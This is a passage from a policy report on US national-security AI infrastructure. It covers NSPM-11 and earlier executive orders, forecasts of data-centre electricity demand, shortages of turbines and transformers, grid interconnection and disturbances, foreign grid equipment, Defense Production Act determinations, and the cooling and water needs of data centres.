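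The roadmap and a classified annex on sensitive security issues were due by 3 September 2026. There was still no public sign of either in early December. Officials may have met the deadline, because NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the roadmap and the annex would be secret. But outsiders cannot tell how much computing the agencies believe they lack.

Apart from the roadmap, NSPM-11 has less on physical inputs than NSM-25, the memorandum it replaced. It mentions chips only in a definition and does not mention electricity. Order 14318 already covered permits for power lines and data centres, so this is not necessarily a retreat. NSPM-11 also drops NSM-25's work on the supply chain, which is harder to explain. Trump promises a supply chain that no one can sever in a conflict, but NSPM-11 orders no new search for its weak points. It instead requires intelligence agencies to study foreign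 AI, including foreign hardware. The classified annex may fill the gap.

Biden's Order 14141 addressed reliance on other countries' infrastructure, while NSPM-11 focuses more on reliance on the companies that supply the government's AI. A military with plenty of chips and power could still lose access to AI if its only supplier withdrew the model. NSPM-11 requires agencies to buy from several suppliers and to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can switch off, weaken or secretly alter a system that the armed forces rely on.

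NSPM-11 gives much more attention to cyber risk. The NSA and other agencies must offer companies help in protecting their most advanced models, including from "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The help may extend to the physical and cyber security of data centres, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also highlights. Agencies must also agree on basic security practices for their own AI. The memo does not mention the possible use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and the only bias it names is ideological.

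Two months later, the administration sent a mixed signal about data centres. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), written to support the National Security Strategy of 2025, warns that potential adversaries want to disrupt supply chains and infrastructure, partly by controlling critical minerals. Yet the White House had dropped data centres from its list of critical technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* and TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage*. Additions to the list included post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

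The change probably matters less than the headlines suggest, because the strategy guides federally funded research. The main obstacles to a new data centre are construction and power supply, which research grants do little to speed up. The new list did not repeal Order 14318 or cancel the roadmap, but it is a reason not to assume that every part of the government now ranks data centres among its highest security priorities.

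### Cooling and the other inputs compared

Cooling, like power, can limit a site, but three of the five documents do not mention it. Only Order 14141 contained substantial provisions on cooling, and these ended when the order was revoked. The Action Plan refers to cooling only indirectly, by listing heating, ventilation and air-conditioning technicians among the workers the industry needs. Order 14318 does not list cooling equipment among its eligible components, although the list is not exhaustive and a manufacturer could still apply. Both July 2025 documents raise the possibility of a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, but that permit covers building work in wetlands and streams, not the supply of water for cooling.

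One likely reason is that a developer can buy chillers and cooling towers privately, while power lines and large power plants need public approval. That would make cooling a less obvious subject for a presidential order, whether or not it is in short supply.

| | NSM-25 (Oct 2024) | Order 14141 (Jan 2025) | Action Plan (July 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
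| **Chips** | Keep the lead; find weak points in supply | Use some US-made chips, or plan to | US factories; tighter export controls | Support for chip projects | In a definition only |
| **Power** | Optional study of demand; faster permits | New clean power, matched hourly | Keep plants open; expand the grid | Support for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal | Not named |
| **Cooling** | Not named | Research; PUE goal below 1.1 | Technicians only | Not named | Not named |
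| **Sites** | Faster permits | At least three each from Defense and Energy, if possible | Federal land; secure military data centres | Faster reviews; federal and military land | Roadmap for secure facilities |
| **Misuse** | Voluntary model tests | Model evaluation as a lease term | Model tests; DNA screening | Not named | Weapons misuse not named |
| **Bias** | Discrimination | Not named | "Ideological bias" | Not named | "Ideological bias" |
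| **Cyber risk** | Classified tests; rules for agencies | Security standards for sites | Threat-sharing centre; model tests | Not named | Shared security practices; help for companies |
| **Legal status** | Replaced, June 2026 | Revoked, July 2025 | Never binding | In force | In force |

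## Electricity supply and grid equipment

The federal orders of 2025 can shorten the review of a data centre, but the centre still needs power plants, transmission lines and transformers, and American buyers now wait years for each. How serious these delays are depends on how much power AI will need, and forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of two.

### How much power data centres may need

The most detailed public estimates come from the Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025) put US data-centre consumption at 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 for 2028. An update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts 2028 near the middle of that range, extends the forecast to 2030, and compares its result with those of the IEA and the Electric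 Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded by power companies.

| Forecast of US data-centre use | Year | Terawatt-hours | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2024 edition | 2028 | 325–580 | 6.7–12.0% |
| Berkeley, 2026 update | 2028 | 464 | not given |
| Berkeley, 2026 update | 2030 | 649 (range 521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI, 2026 | 2030 | about 390–800 | not given |
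| IEA, 2025 | 2030 | about 430 | not given |

The laboratory estimates how many servers American data centres will have each year, multiplies the number of each type by its average power draw, and multiplies the total by PUE to account for cooling and other overhead. The result depends heavily on how much the chips are used. In the central case, AI servers handling inference run at 20% of capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 terawatt-hours, while cutting accelerator deliveries by 15% subtracts 71 terawatt-hours. Smith and colleagues do not model a shortage of grid power, so they forecast what companies would use if the grid could supply it.

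Forecasts in gigawatts are harder to compare, because a gigawatt can mean either average load or the size of a grid connection. Data centres use about half the power they reserve, since they keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. At that rate, 649 terawatt-hours a year means an average load of 74 gigawatts but connections of 148 gigawatts. The Energy Department has cited a range of 35 to 108 gigawatts of added data-centre demand by 2030. The central Berkeley forecast shows growth from 2024 to 2030 of 52 gigawatts in average load, or 104 gigawatts in connections, so it could fall in the lower part of the department's range or close to the top, depending on which measure the range uses.

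Requests to utilities overstate demand further. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt campus may ask three utilities for a connection and build wherever it gets an answer first, which adds 1,500 megawatts to the requests. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, has warned that such duplicates can lead to double counting. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, now screens requests for duplicates and for projects that are unlikely to go ahead. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires developers to disclose more about their requests.

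In Texas, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds the growth the grid operator expected. *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, a March 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 163 gigawatts of data centres in development on the state's main grid, more than the Berkeley forecast implies for the whole country in 2030. The operator expected about 32 gigawatts of new data-centre load by 2031, according to the Belfer Center. Much of the remaining capacity will presumably be built later or not at all.

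Estimates can also err in the other direction. Smith and colleagues found that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, at the low end of the laboratory's earlier estimate, but their forecast for 2030 is 50% higher than the one the IEA published in early 2025. Industry analysts have cut their forecasts of how many accelerators will ship in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because they now expect fewer, more powerful chips. According to Smith, orders and construction sites support a forecast for three or four years, and longer forecasts are much more speculative. A new gas plant can take longer than that to build, so utilities must commit before they know whether the customers will come.

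Data-centre demand is also geographically concentrated, which national totals don't show. Virginia is the only state where data centres already use more than 20% of the electricity, and EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) projects that their share there will reach 39–57% by 2030.

### Power plants

Under current policies, Blanford and colleagues expect natural gas to provide most of the additional electricity for data centres. The main obstacle is a shortage of turbines, which burn the gas and drive the generators. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put global orders at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts (EconoTimes, *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*, 2026). Buyers wait about six years, or six to seven according to CSIS. S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term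 data center constraints in PJM* (2026) reports that a consultant to PJM also sees turbines as a possible limit on growth there.

Some developers and power suppliers are buying used turbines, and others order turbines before they have a customer. The oil company Chevron bought seven large turbines about two years before it signed the twenty-year Microsoft contract they will serve, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Ordering early helps companies that can bear the risk, but makes everyone else wait longer.

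A more common way to avoid relying on the grid is behind-the-meter power, which is generated at a site for its own use. Developers intend to use it at about a third of planned data centres, mostly with gas, according to research described in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. A site with its own turbines need not wait for a transmission line, but its developer has to buy them from the same manufacturers that supply the power companies. Some developers have instead installed banks of smaller, less efficient gas engines. A data centre can also buy the output of an existing power plant next door, but the rest of the grid then loses that supply, which was one of the concerns behind the Texas law.

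Turbines also create a dependence on China for yttrium, a metal that manufacturers use in the blades' heat-resistant coatings (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026, *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*). A data centre that generates its own power, avoiding the public grid and any Chinese equipment on it, may still rely on Chinese yttrium.

Restarting a closed nuclear reactor avoids most of the construction. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $1.52 billion loan for the Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, and a $1 billion loan for the Crane plant in Pennsylvania. But few closed reactors are fit to restart, and these two would together supply less than two gigawatts. The department also wants at least five more gigawatts from reactors already running. Its largest recent loan package, $26.5 billion for utilities in Georgia and Alabama, supports more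 than 16 gigawatts of dispatchable power.

### The connection to the grid

Interconnection is the study, approval and building work that connects a large user or a power plant to the grid. Engineers must check that the lines can carry the extra power at the busiest hours, even after a failure elsewhere, and a project may have to wait for new lines or substations. CSIS reports that the process in PJM has lengthened from two years to eight. Projects totalling 46 gigawatts have signed agreements but still cannot start construction, so faster studies alone would not solve the problem. PJM's interim chief executive blamed transmission upgrades, permits and supply chains, and expected little new capacity before 2032.

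Large loads, mainly data centres, add 35.1 gigawatts to PJM's forecast peak demand between 2026 and 2031, according to the energy data company Modo Energy. Demand from all other customers falls slightly, so the total rises by 34.6 gigawatts. PJM's executives have warned of a 60-gigawatt shortfall over ten years unless the region builds power plants at an unprecedented rate, according to Energy Connects' *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom*. That warning rests on the same uncertain demand forecasts. PJM's latest auction, which buys supply in advance, is firmer evidence of a shortfall. It secured 6.5 gigawatts less than the region needs for the year starting in mid-2027.

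Utilities can carry more power on existing lines by replacing old wires with better conductors on the same towers. The Energy Department has a $1.9 billion programme for this and similar upgrades. In October 2025, it also directed FERC to consider faster ways of connecting large users to the grid.

Data centres can also agree to go without grid power when demand peaks. A grid needs enough capacity for its busiest hours, and much of that capacity is idle for the rest of the year. Suppose a region could supply a new 600-megawatt campus for all but 100 hours of the year. If the campus drew no grid power in those hours, it would give up just over 1% of its annual supply and could open without waiting for a new power plant. It could keep running during those hours on its own generators or batteries, though covering a four-hour peak at full load with batteries would take 2,400 megawatt-hours of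 storage.

Researchers disagree about how much data centres can reduce demand when the grid is under stress. CSIS describes them as having little ability to do so. Harvard engineers cited by the Belfer Center modelled computing jobs minute by minute and found that the way jobs queue shapes a site's electricity use, which suggests that operators could schedule some jobs away from peaks. Nobody yet knows which incentives would persuade operators to do this. The chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so operators have good reason to keep them busy.

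Using backup generators is a more limited form of the same idea. Before Winter Storm Fern, the Energy Department asked grid operators to be ready to call on generators at data centres and other industrial sites as a last resort against blackouts. Several operators requested and received orders allowing them to do so.

*What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, from the research institute RAND, concludes that no single reform will be enough. It recommends better federal planning and permitting, more open and faster interconnection, technology that gets more from existing lines, and emergency use of extra generation and demand cuts. RAND estimates that together these measures could materially increase the power available by 2030 if policymakers act quickly.

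### Transformers and substations

The grid needs transformers because long lines waste less energy at high voltage. To deliver power P at voltage V, a line must carry a current of P/V, and it loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. Power travels long distances at hundreds of thousands of volts, and transformers at substations then lower the voltage in stages before delivery to users.

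A transformer has two copper coils around a steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. Large transformers need grain-oriented electrical steel, which only one American mill makes. The steel's crystals line up so that the core wastes little energy as its magnetic field reverses 120 times a second.

In a Wood Mackenzie survey cited by Global Data Center Hub, large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer who orders the transformer when construction starts will probably finish the building first. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, 2026) reports that this has already happened in Silicon Valley, where two new data centres stood finished but idle for lack of electrical equipment.

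Transformer manufacturers have struggled to expand because the work needs specialised materials and skilled manual labour, and because each utility orders to its own specifications (Gordon, 2026, *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*). Imports make up most of the American supply, and US tariffs have also raised the price of both finished transformers and the steel and copper that domestic factories need. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030, even with new factories on the way.

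A Johns Hopkins University study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao estimated the size of the gap under different conditions. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports the results:

| Conditions over the next four years | Shortage of transformers | Shortage of other key grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest growth in demand | None | About 16% |
| High growth in demand | Almost 15% | 30% |
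| High growth and a trade disruption | About 25% | 36% |

The disruption case assumes that unstable trading partners cut deliveries of materials by up to 70%. Data centres could account for as much as two-thirds of the expected shortfall. If the demand forecasts prove too high, there could be enough transformers, but other equipment would still run short.

Data-centre developers can pay more than most utilities for early delivery of transformers, which gets their sites running sooner but does not increase the number of transformers. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, quotes Dvorkin's warning that utilities must outbid these buyers and that households pay the premium through their bills. A small utility that is outbid may have to keep an ageing transformer in service.

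Standard transformer designs would help more widely, because utilities could swap one unit for another and factories could make the same model repeatedly. Sensors that track each transformer's load could let utilities get more from the ones they have. Gordon argues that a government stockpile is less promising, because a transformer built for one substation may not fit another. Gordon also recommends tax credits for American factories and a second producer of electrical steel.

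### When many data centres disconnect at once

The last stage is the data centre site, where batteries and backup generators protect the computers from problems on the grid. If the voltage dips, a data centre can switch to its own supply within a fraction of a second. This is sensible for one site, but it is dangerous for the grid when dozens of sites switch at the same time.

This is why the disturbance in northern Virginia in July 2024 was serious. When 60 data centres disconnected, power plants were still producing the 1,500 megawatts those sites had been using a moment earlier. A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so the surplus goes into the spinning generators and speeds them up. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz in North America. In the first moments, before any controls respond:

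**rise in frequency per second = 60 × surplus power ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)**

Suppose the spinning machines on a grid store 2,000 gigawatt-seconds of energy. If 1.5 gigawatts of demand suddenly disconnected, the surplus generation would raise the frequency by about 0.02 hertz a second, slowly enough for automatic controls to reduce generation. A surplus ten times as large would raise it ten times as fast. Voltage is often the more immediate danger locally, because it rises where demand has dropped and can cause protective devices to disconnect more equipment. If power plants also shut down, the surplus can become a shortage and the failure can spread.

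Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they are less used to losing so many customers at once. The computers at Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone draw about two-thirds as much power as all 60 sites did, so a shock of this kind no longer requires that many sites. Grid operators can reduce the danger by requiring data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage and to reconnect in stages, because 1,500 megawatts of load returning at once would also disturb the grid. AI training may add a subtler problem, because thousands of chips start and pause together, which can make a site's demand swing rapidly. The Belfer Center lists the effect of these swings on power plants and the wider grid among the questions that still need research.

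### Foreign equipment

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (June 2026) studies how far shortages of electrical equipment could hold back AI by 2030. RAND identified the critical equipment for three ways of powering a data centre: the public grid, behind-the-meter generation, and "bridge power", which runs a site off the grid, typically until a connection is ready. It assessed where the supply chain for each type of equipment was vulnerable and how that would affect the grid's ability to meet AI demand. RAND found many critical energy supply chains vulnerable and warns that equipment problems can slow projects of all three kinds. It also says that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

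All three routes need some of the same equipment. A site that generates its own power instead of connecting to the grid still needs switchgear, which controls and isolates circuits, and usually transformers. On-site power therefore avoids the interconnection queue but only part of the equipment shortage.

Estimates of China's role vary with what they count:

- Chinese manufacturers make 70–90% of essential grid components such as batteries, control systems and inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026).
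- China supplies over half of US imports of grid batteries and low-voltage transformers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025).
- Its share is close to 30% in some categories of transformer and switchgear, by an estimate of Dvorkin's in CFi.CN's *美国万亿AI基建命门，被中国制造死死卡住* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

These figures don't show that China supplies most of the large transformers in American substations. Idaho National Laboratory describes a different weakness, a lack of domestic capacity to make transformers for the highest voltages. But dependence on Chinese suppliers may be growing. A Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted by CFi.CN says the shortage is worst for transformers above 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly, able to carry 100 megawatts), and that data centres have turned to Chinese makers for these to get faster delivery.

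Foreign equipment can expose the grid to attack as well as create dependence, because someone could use remote access to disrupt the equipment after it is installed. An inverter with a data connection carries that risk, but a steel core or copper winding does not. Gordon wants security rules to reflect that difference. Carnegie Mellon University's *Electrotech Moneyball* argues similarly that treating the whole supply chain as one emergency would paralyse the construction the country needs.

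### Emergency powers and the money behind them

President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 through Executive Order 14156. The order found that inadequate energy production and infrastructure threatened the economy and national security, and that foreign adversaries had exploited this weakness. It did not fund any equipment, but it became a basis for stronger measures fifteen months later.

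On 20 April 2026, Trump issued five determinations under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, the provision for funding industrial capacity. They cover grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on grid equipment, cites Executive Order 14156 and makes the three findings that section 303 normally requires: the equipment is essential to national defence, industry cannot provide it in time without help, and federal support is the most practical way to get it. The equipment includes transformers, circuit breakers, transmission lines, electrical steel and the tools for making them.

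Trump then used another clause of section 303 to waive the section's usual requirements, including the requirement to make these findings. The waiver matters mainly because section 303 limits how much the government may invest to fix a shortage. The Biden administration had made a similar determination for transformers and grid components in 2022, and the government waived the investment limit for power and storage supply chains in 2023, according to CSIS.

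The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) is broader and vaguer. It covers "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", including engineering, site preparation, permitting and early-stage finance, and attributes the shortage to financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers. Neither document mentions AI or data centres, so both would help AI only by strengthening the whole power system.

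The Energy Department can now make grants, loans and loan guarantees, buy equipment, promise future purchases or take shares in companies, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A promise to buy could give transformer makers the assured demand that Biden's Executive Order 14141 sought for them. A separate part of the Defense Production Act, Title I, lets the government put some purchase orders ahead of others. An executive order in March 2026 gave the Energy Department that power for energy contracts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*.

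The determinations came with no money of their own. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, identified three possible sources:

- **$1 billion** that Congress had already provided for the Defense Production Act, some of which the government may have committed to a deal with the mining company MP Materials;
- **$375 million** for the Energy Department to strengthen the supply of transformers and grid components, which it could probably use only for supporting work such as planning;
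- **$30.4 billion** that the Defense Department requested for the 2027 financial year, of which $30 billion needed a special budget bill, and only part of which might reach the Energy Department.

In September 2026 the Energy Department committed $1.9 billion to 31 grid projects from its programme for upgrading transmission, not from section 303. JPMorganChase estimates that the grid needs about $1 trillion of investment through 2035.

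The federation welcomed the attention to grid equipment but doubted that the government could support five large sectors at once without more staff, money and a clear order of priority. It also noted the criticism of "intermittent" energy in Order 14156, which suggests that wind and solar projects will struggle to qualify. The administration's tariffs also make transformers and electrical steel more expensive, even though the determination treats both as dangerously scarce.

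Trump added a restriction on supply in August 2026 when he declared a second emergency, over foreign equipment on the high-voltage grid (White House, Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). The order covers transformers, inverters, batteries, generators and control systems (White & Case, *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment*). Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 countries whose suppliers fall under the order and notes that, of these, only China typically supplies a wide range of power equipment.

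Executive Order 14420 bans new transactions only where the energy secretary finds an undue risk, according to Steptoe's *Executive Order 14420 National Emergency Declaration Imposes New Restrictions*. The secretary must also look for risky equipment already on the grid and recommend isolating, monitoring or replacing it. Strict enforcement would reduce the grid's exposure to sabotage but would probably lengthen the wait for transformers and batteries, at least until factories elsewhere expanded. Replacing installed equipment would add to orders for new equipment.

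### Arms factories and data centres on the same grid

The factories that supply the US armed forces need power from the same grids as data centres. The CSIS study examines whether those grids could support a large increase in arms production. It considers three cases: output slightly above current rates, a military build-up, and a war in the Indo-Pacific lasting about five years.

Its researchers broke weapons down into their materials and multiplied the weight of each material by its embodied energy, which is the total energy needed to produce a kilogram from raw resources. Steel takes 25.3 megajoules a kilogram, aluminium 155 and titanium 361, so a tonne of titanium represents about 100 megawatt-hours. They then multiplied the energy in each weapon by the number produced, and mapped the result onto the places where American plants make the materials.

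In CSIS's war scenario, production needs 17.4 petajoules of energy a year, five times the baseline. Aluminium accounts for the largest share, partly because the scenario includes large numbers of uncrewed boats. The total, which includes gas and other fuels as well as electricity, averages about 550 megawatts, roughly half of what the computers at New Carlisle draw. CSIS expects its figure to be too low because it leaves out final assembly and many types of weapon, but even ten times as much would be small compared with national supply. The country has enough energy for wartime production, and CSIS sees the difficulty as delivering it to particular regions.

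The clearest case is the region served by the grid operator PJM, which has 55% of US titanium capacity, 50% of aluminium, 31% of steel and 12% of chip manufacturing. Planned data centres there total 48.5 gigawatts, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, rates the region's risk of an electricity shortfall as elevated and expects it to become high by 2029. A single regional emergency could interrupt several military supply chains at once.

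High electricity prices may shut factories even without a blackout. An aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, shut down for 9 to 12 months in 2022 when its power costs tripled. Data centres can usually pay more for electricity than smelters can, so a tight market could price out metal producers long before the grid runs out of power. In Texas, where chip factories share a grid with the 163 gigawatts of planned data centres, the danger is a sudden loss of power. During a winter storm in 2021, Samsung and two other manufacturers had to shut their plants there to keep power flowing to homes. The shutdowns ruined hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

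*The Grid Is the Arsenal*, published by CIMSEC, a group that studies maritime security, goes further than this evidence allows when it argues that the ability to increase missile production depends on power as well as on money and minerals. Several experts told the CSIS team that budgets would limit military production well before energy did. The 48.5 gigawatts is also only planned, and some of those sites will never open. The American Gas Foundation supported the CSIS study and has an interest in its recommendation to approve gas pipelines faster, but the study's figures on where the factories are do not depend on that recommendation.

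Federal law already has a category for the electrical infrastructure that serves critical defence facilities, but the government applies it almost exclusively to military bases. CSIS's main proposal is to extend it to smelters, steel mills and chip factories, with faster permits and federal finance for the power lines and plants that serve them. The Defense Department would first have to identify its smaller suppliers, many of which it cannot trace. Even the bases are not secure, because they depend on a grid that states increasingly shape, and Santos (2026), in a Belfer Center brief, finds that state energy policy does not systematically take military needs into account.

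## Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so a site needs about as much cooling capacity as power. Removing the heat takes equipment, more electricity and often water, which tends to be scarcest on hot afternoons when the grid is under most strain.

### From the chip to the loop

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Its transistors switch by moving tiny electric charges billions of times a second, and resistance turns the energy of each movement into heat. A little energy leaves as signals on network cables and becomes heat in the machines that receive them. A single 135-kilowatt rack therefore gives off as much heat as 90 household heaters of 1.5 kilowatts each.

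Most data centres still blow cold air through their racks, but a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) puts the airflow for a 47-kilowatt rack at 5,000 cubic feet a minute, or 2.4 cubic metres a second, which is already impractical. At the same ratio, a 135-kilowatt rack would need nearly seven cubic metres a second. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so doubling the flow takes about eight times the power.

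Estimates of how much power a rack can draw before air cooling becomes inadequate vary. Cruzes puts the limit at 20–30 kilowatts and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) at about 35, while Clancy and Naugle consider liquid cooling necessary only above 100. The estimates probably differ because they define air cooling differently, since a water-fed radiator on the back of a rack lets its fans remove more heat. Current AI racks exceed all three limits, with NVIDIA's GB300 at 135 kilowatts and Vera Rubin at 227. Zhang, Masanet and Wang report in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) that projections of 500–600 kilowatts a rack are increasingly common.

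AI racks typically use direct-to-chip cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the processors. Fans still cool the memory, power supplies and other parts, which produce at least 20% of the heat, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). In a 135-kilowatt rack, that is at least 27 kilowatts, close to Cruzes's limit for air cooling alone.

Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Pumps carry the warm fluid away, or the fluid boils on the chips and condenses above them. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) attributes immersion cooling's slow spread to cost and the difficulty of converting existing halls. Clancy and Naugle give 175 kilowatts as the upper limit for direct-to-chip cooling, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has already passed it.

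The amount of water a loop must circulate follows from the heat it carries:

**flow = heat ÷ (specific heat of water × temperature rise)**

Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules. Removing one megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 °C therefore requires about 24 kilograms, or 24 litres, a second (1,000,000 ÷ 41,860). A 135-kilowatt rack would need about three litres a second, and a gigawatt campus about 24,000. The same water recirculates, so the loop consumes almost none. A company that calls its cooling "closed-loop" may be referring only to this stage.

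### From the loop to the outside air

The loop passes its heat to equipment outdoors. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air across pipes of warm coolant. It uses no water, but the air must be a few degrees cooler than the coolant needs to be. On hotter days a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, has to provide the rest of the cooling.

A cooling tower cools water by evaporating some of it. This can bring the remaining water down towards the wet-bulb temperature, which is well below the ordinary air temperature in dry weather. Many newer sites use dry cooling for most of the year and add evaporation on the hottest days.

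Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. One megawatt of heat is 86,400 megajoules a day, so removing it entirely by evaporation uses 36,000 kilograms (36 cubic metres) of water a day. One gigawatt would use about 36,000 cubic metres (9.5 million US gallons) a day. This is 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Operators report water use in the same unit, but count only the electricity that reaches the computers.

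| Case | Litres per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation (the sum above) | 1.5 |
| One provider's evaporatively cooled sites, 2024 | 1.55 |
| Twelve operators in the United States, 2024 | 0.06–1.36 |
| Average of the five large cloud companies among them | 0.55 |
| Average of the seven companies that rent out space | 0.65 |

The operator figures come from Han and colleagues, who estimated some of them because companies report water and electricity in different ways. The provider that reports its evaporatively cooled sites separately has a figure very close to the theoretical one. The company-wide averages are lower mainly because they include sites that use dry cooling for all or part of the year. Cold air also carries away some heat directly, even from a wet tower.

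A data centre's water use depends heavily on the outdoor temperature at which its controls start evaporative cooling. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid-cooled sites in 57 cities and found that median water use was 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour when evaporation began at 1 °C, 0.37 at 20 °C and 0.03 at 30 °C. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that a hybrid cooler cut measured water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour, without using more energy, in a 24-month trial by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

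Some sites use more than 1.5 litres. The tower also has to remove heat from the chillers' compressors. The highest figure in Zhang's model was 2.63 litres. Han and colleagues cite monthly readings above 9 litres in Arizona, which the computers' heat alone cannot explain.

### Water on the hottest day

A data centre that uses little water over a year can still need a lot on its peak day, and the water utility has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that day. Microsoft expects a site in Wisconsin to use an average of 87 cubic metres a day but has asked for a capacity of 2,650, about thirty times as much.

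Meta's planned one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, is a larger example. The company says it will use no water for most of the year, but its agreement with the city reserves about 30,000 cubic metres a day, not far below the 36,000 in the sum. Up to half of the reserved water may return as wastewater. The full supply is due in 2031, and Han and colleagues warn that the campus may be unable to run at full capacity before then.

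Evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computers typically requires an estimated 1,900–9,500 cubic metres a day of reserved water capacity. The theoretical figure is 3,600, but utilities must also allow for hot weather, a safety margin and the water that drains away unevaporated. In the last national survey, in 2006, the average American water system had only 2,700 cubic metres a day to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, one developer asked for about 23,000 cubic metres a day, which the county could not supply.

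Unlike electricity, water is rarely moved far, so a surplus in one region does little for another. By 2030, data centres could account for only about 1% of what US public water systems withdraw in a year. But if they keep using water at the 2024 rate, they would need 2.6 to 5.5 million cubic metres a day of new peak capacity. New York City uses about 3.8 million on an average day. With steady efficiency gains, data centres would need 0.9 to 2.3 million.

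Han and colleagues also cite a forecast by the consultancy E3 that within five years water will matter more than access to power in choosing sites. That is probably too strong, because a developer without water can usually use dry cooling instead, but no design works without electricity.

### How a drought becomes a power shortage

Dry cooling needs extra electricity in hot weather. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026) argue in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* that water can therefore act as a form of power capacity. They cite a technology company's figures for central Europe, which put peak PUE at 1.35 for a dry system backed by chillers and 1.10 for evaporative cooling.

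Suppose the 600-megawatt site from the earlier example has both systems. With water, it can run 545 megawatts of computers. If a drought cuts off the water, the same computers and their cooling would need 736 megawatts. The site has only 600, so the operator must switch off about 100 megawatts of computing, nearly a fifth of the total, or find more power. Nearby data centres would need extra power at the same time, while homes and offices ran air conditioners. Many power plants also need water for cooling, so a severe drought could reduce supply as demand rose.

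The energy penalty for cooling without water is smaller at the best new sites. Ren and colleagues simulate a liquid-cooled data centre that uses no water, at locations in Virginia and Texas. Its PUE averages below 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. These high-demand periods can last 5–12 hours a day over several months, too long for ordinary backup batteries to cover. An operator can install fewer computers and leave power unused in winter, or install more and slow them down in summer.

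Ren and colleagues calculate that evaporative cooling at every US data centre built after 2023 could free 10–30 gigawatts for computing by 2030. This is an upper bound, since it assumes rapid growth and enough water everywhere. Ren and Wierman also co-wrote the Han paper, which shows that many communities lack that water. Northern Virginia's Loudoun Water had less than 114,000 cubic metres a day available in 2022. Most of its data centres use dry cooling, and they could need 76,000–189,000 cubic metres a day if all of them switched to evaporation. Some of the evidence for evaporation, including the common claim that it cuts summer electricity use by 25–35%, comes from companies that want to use the water.

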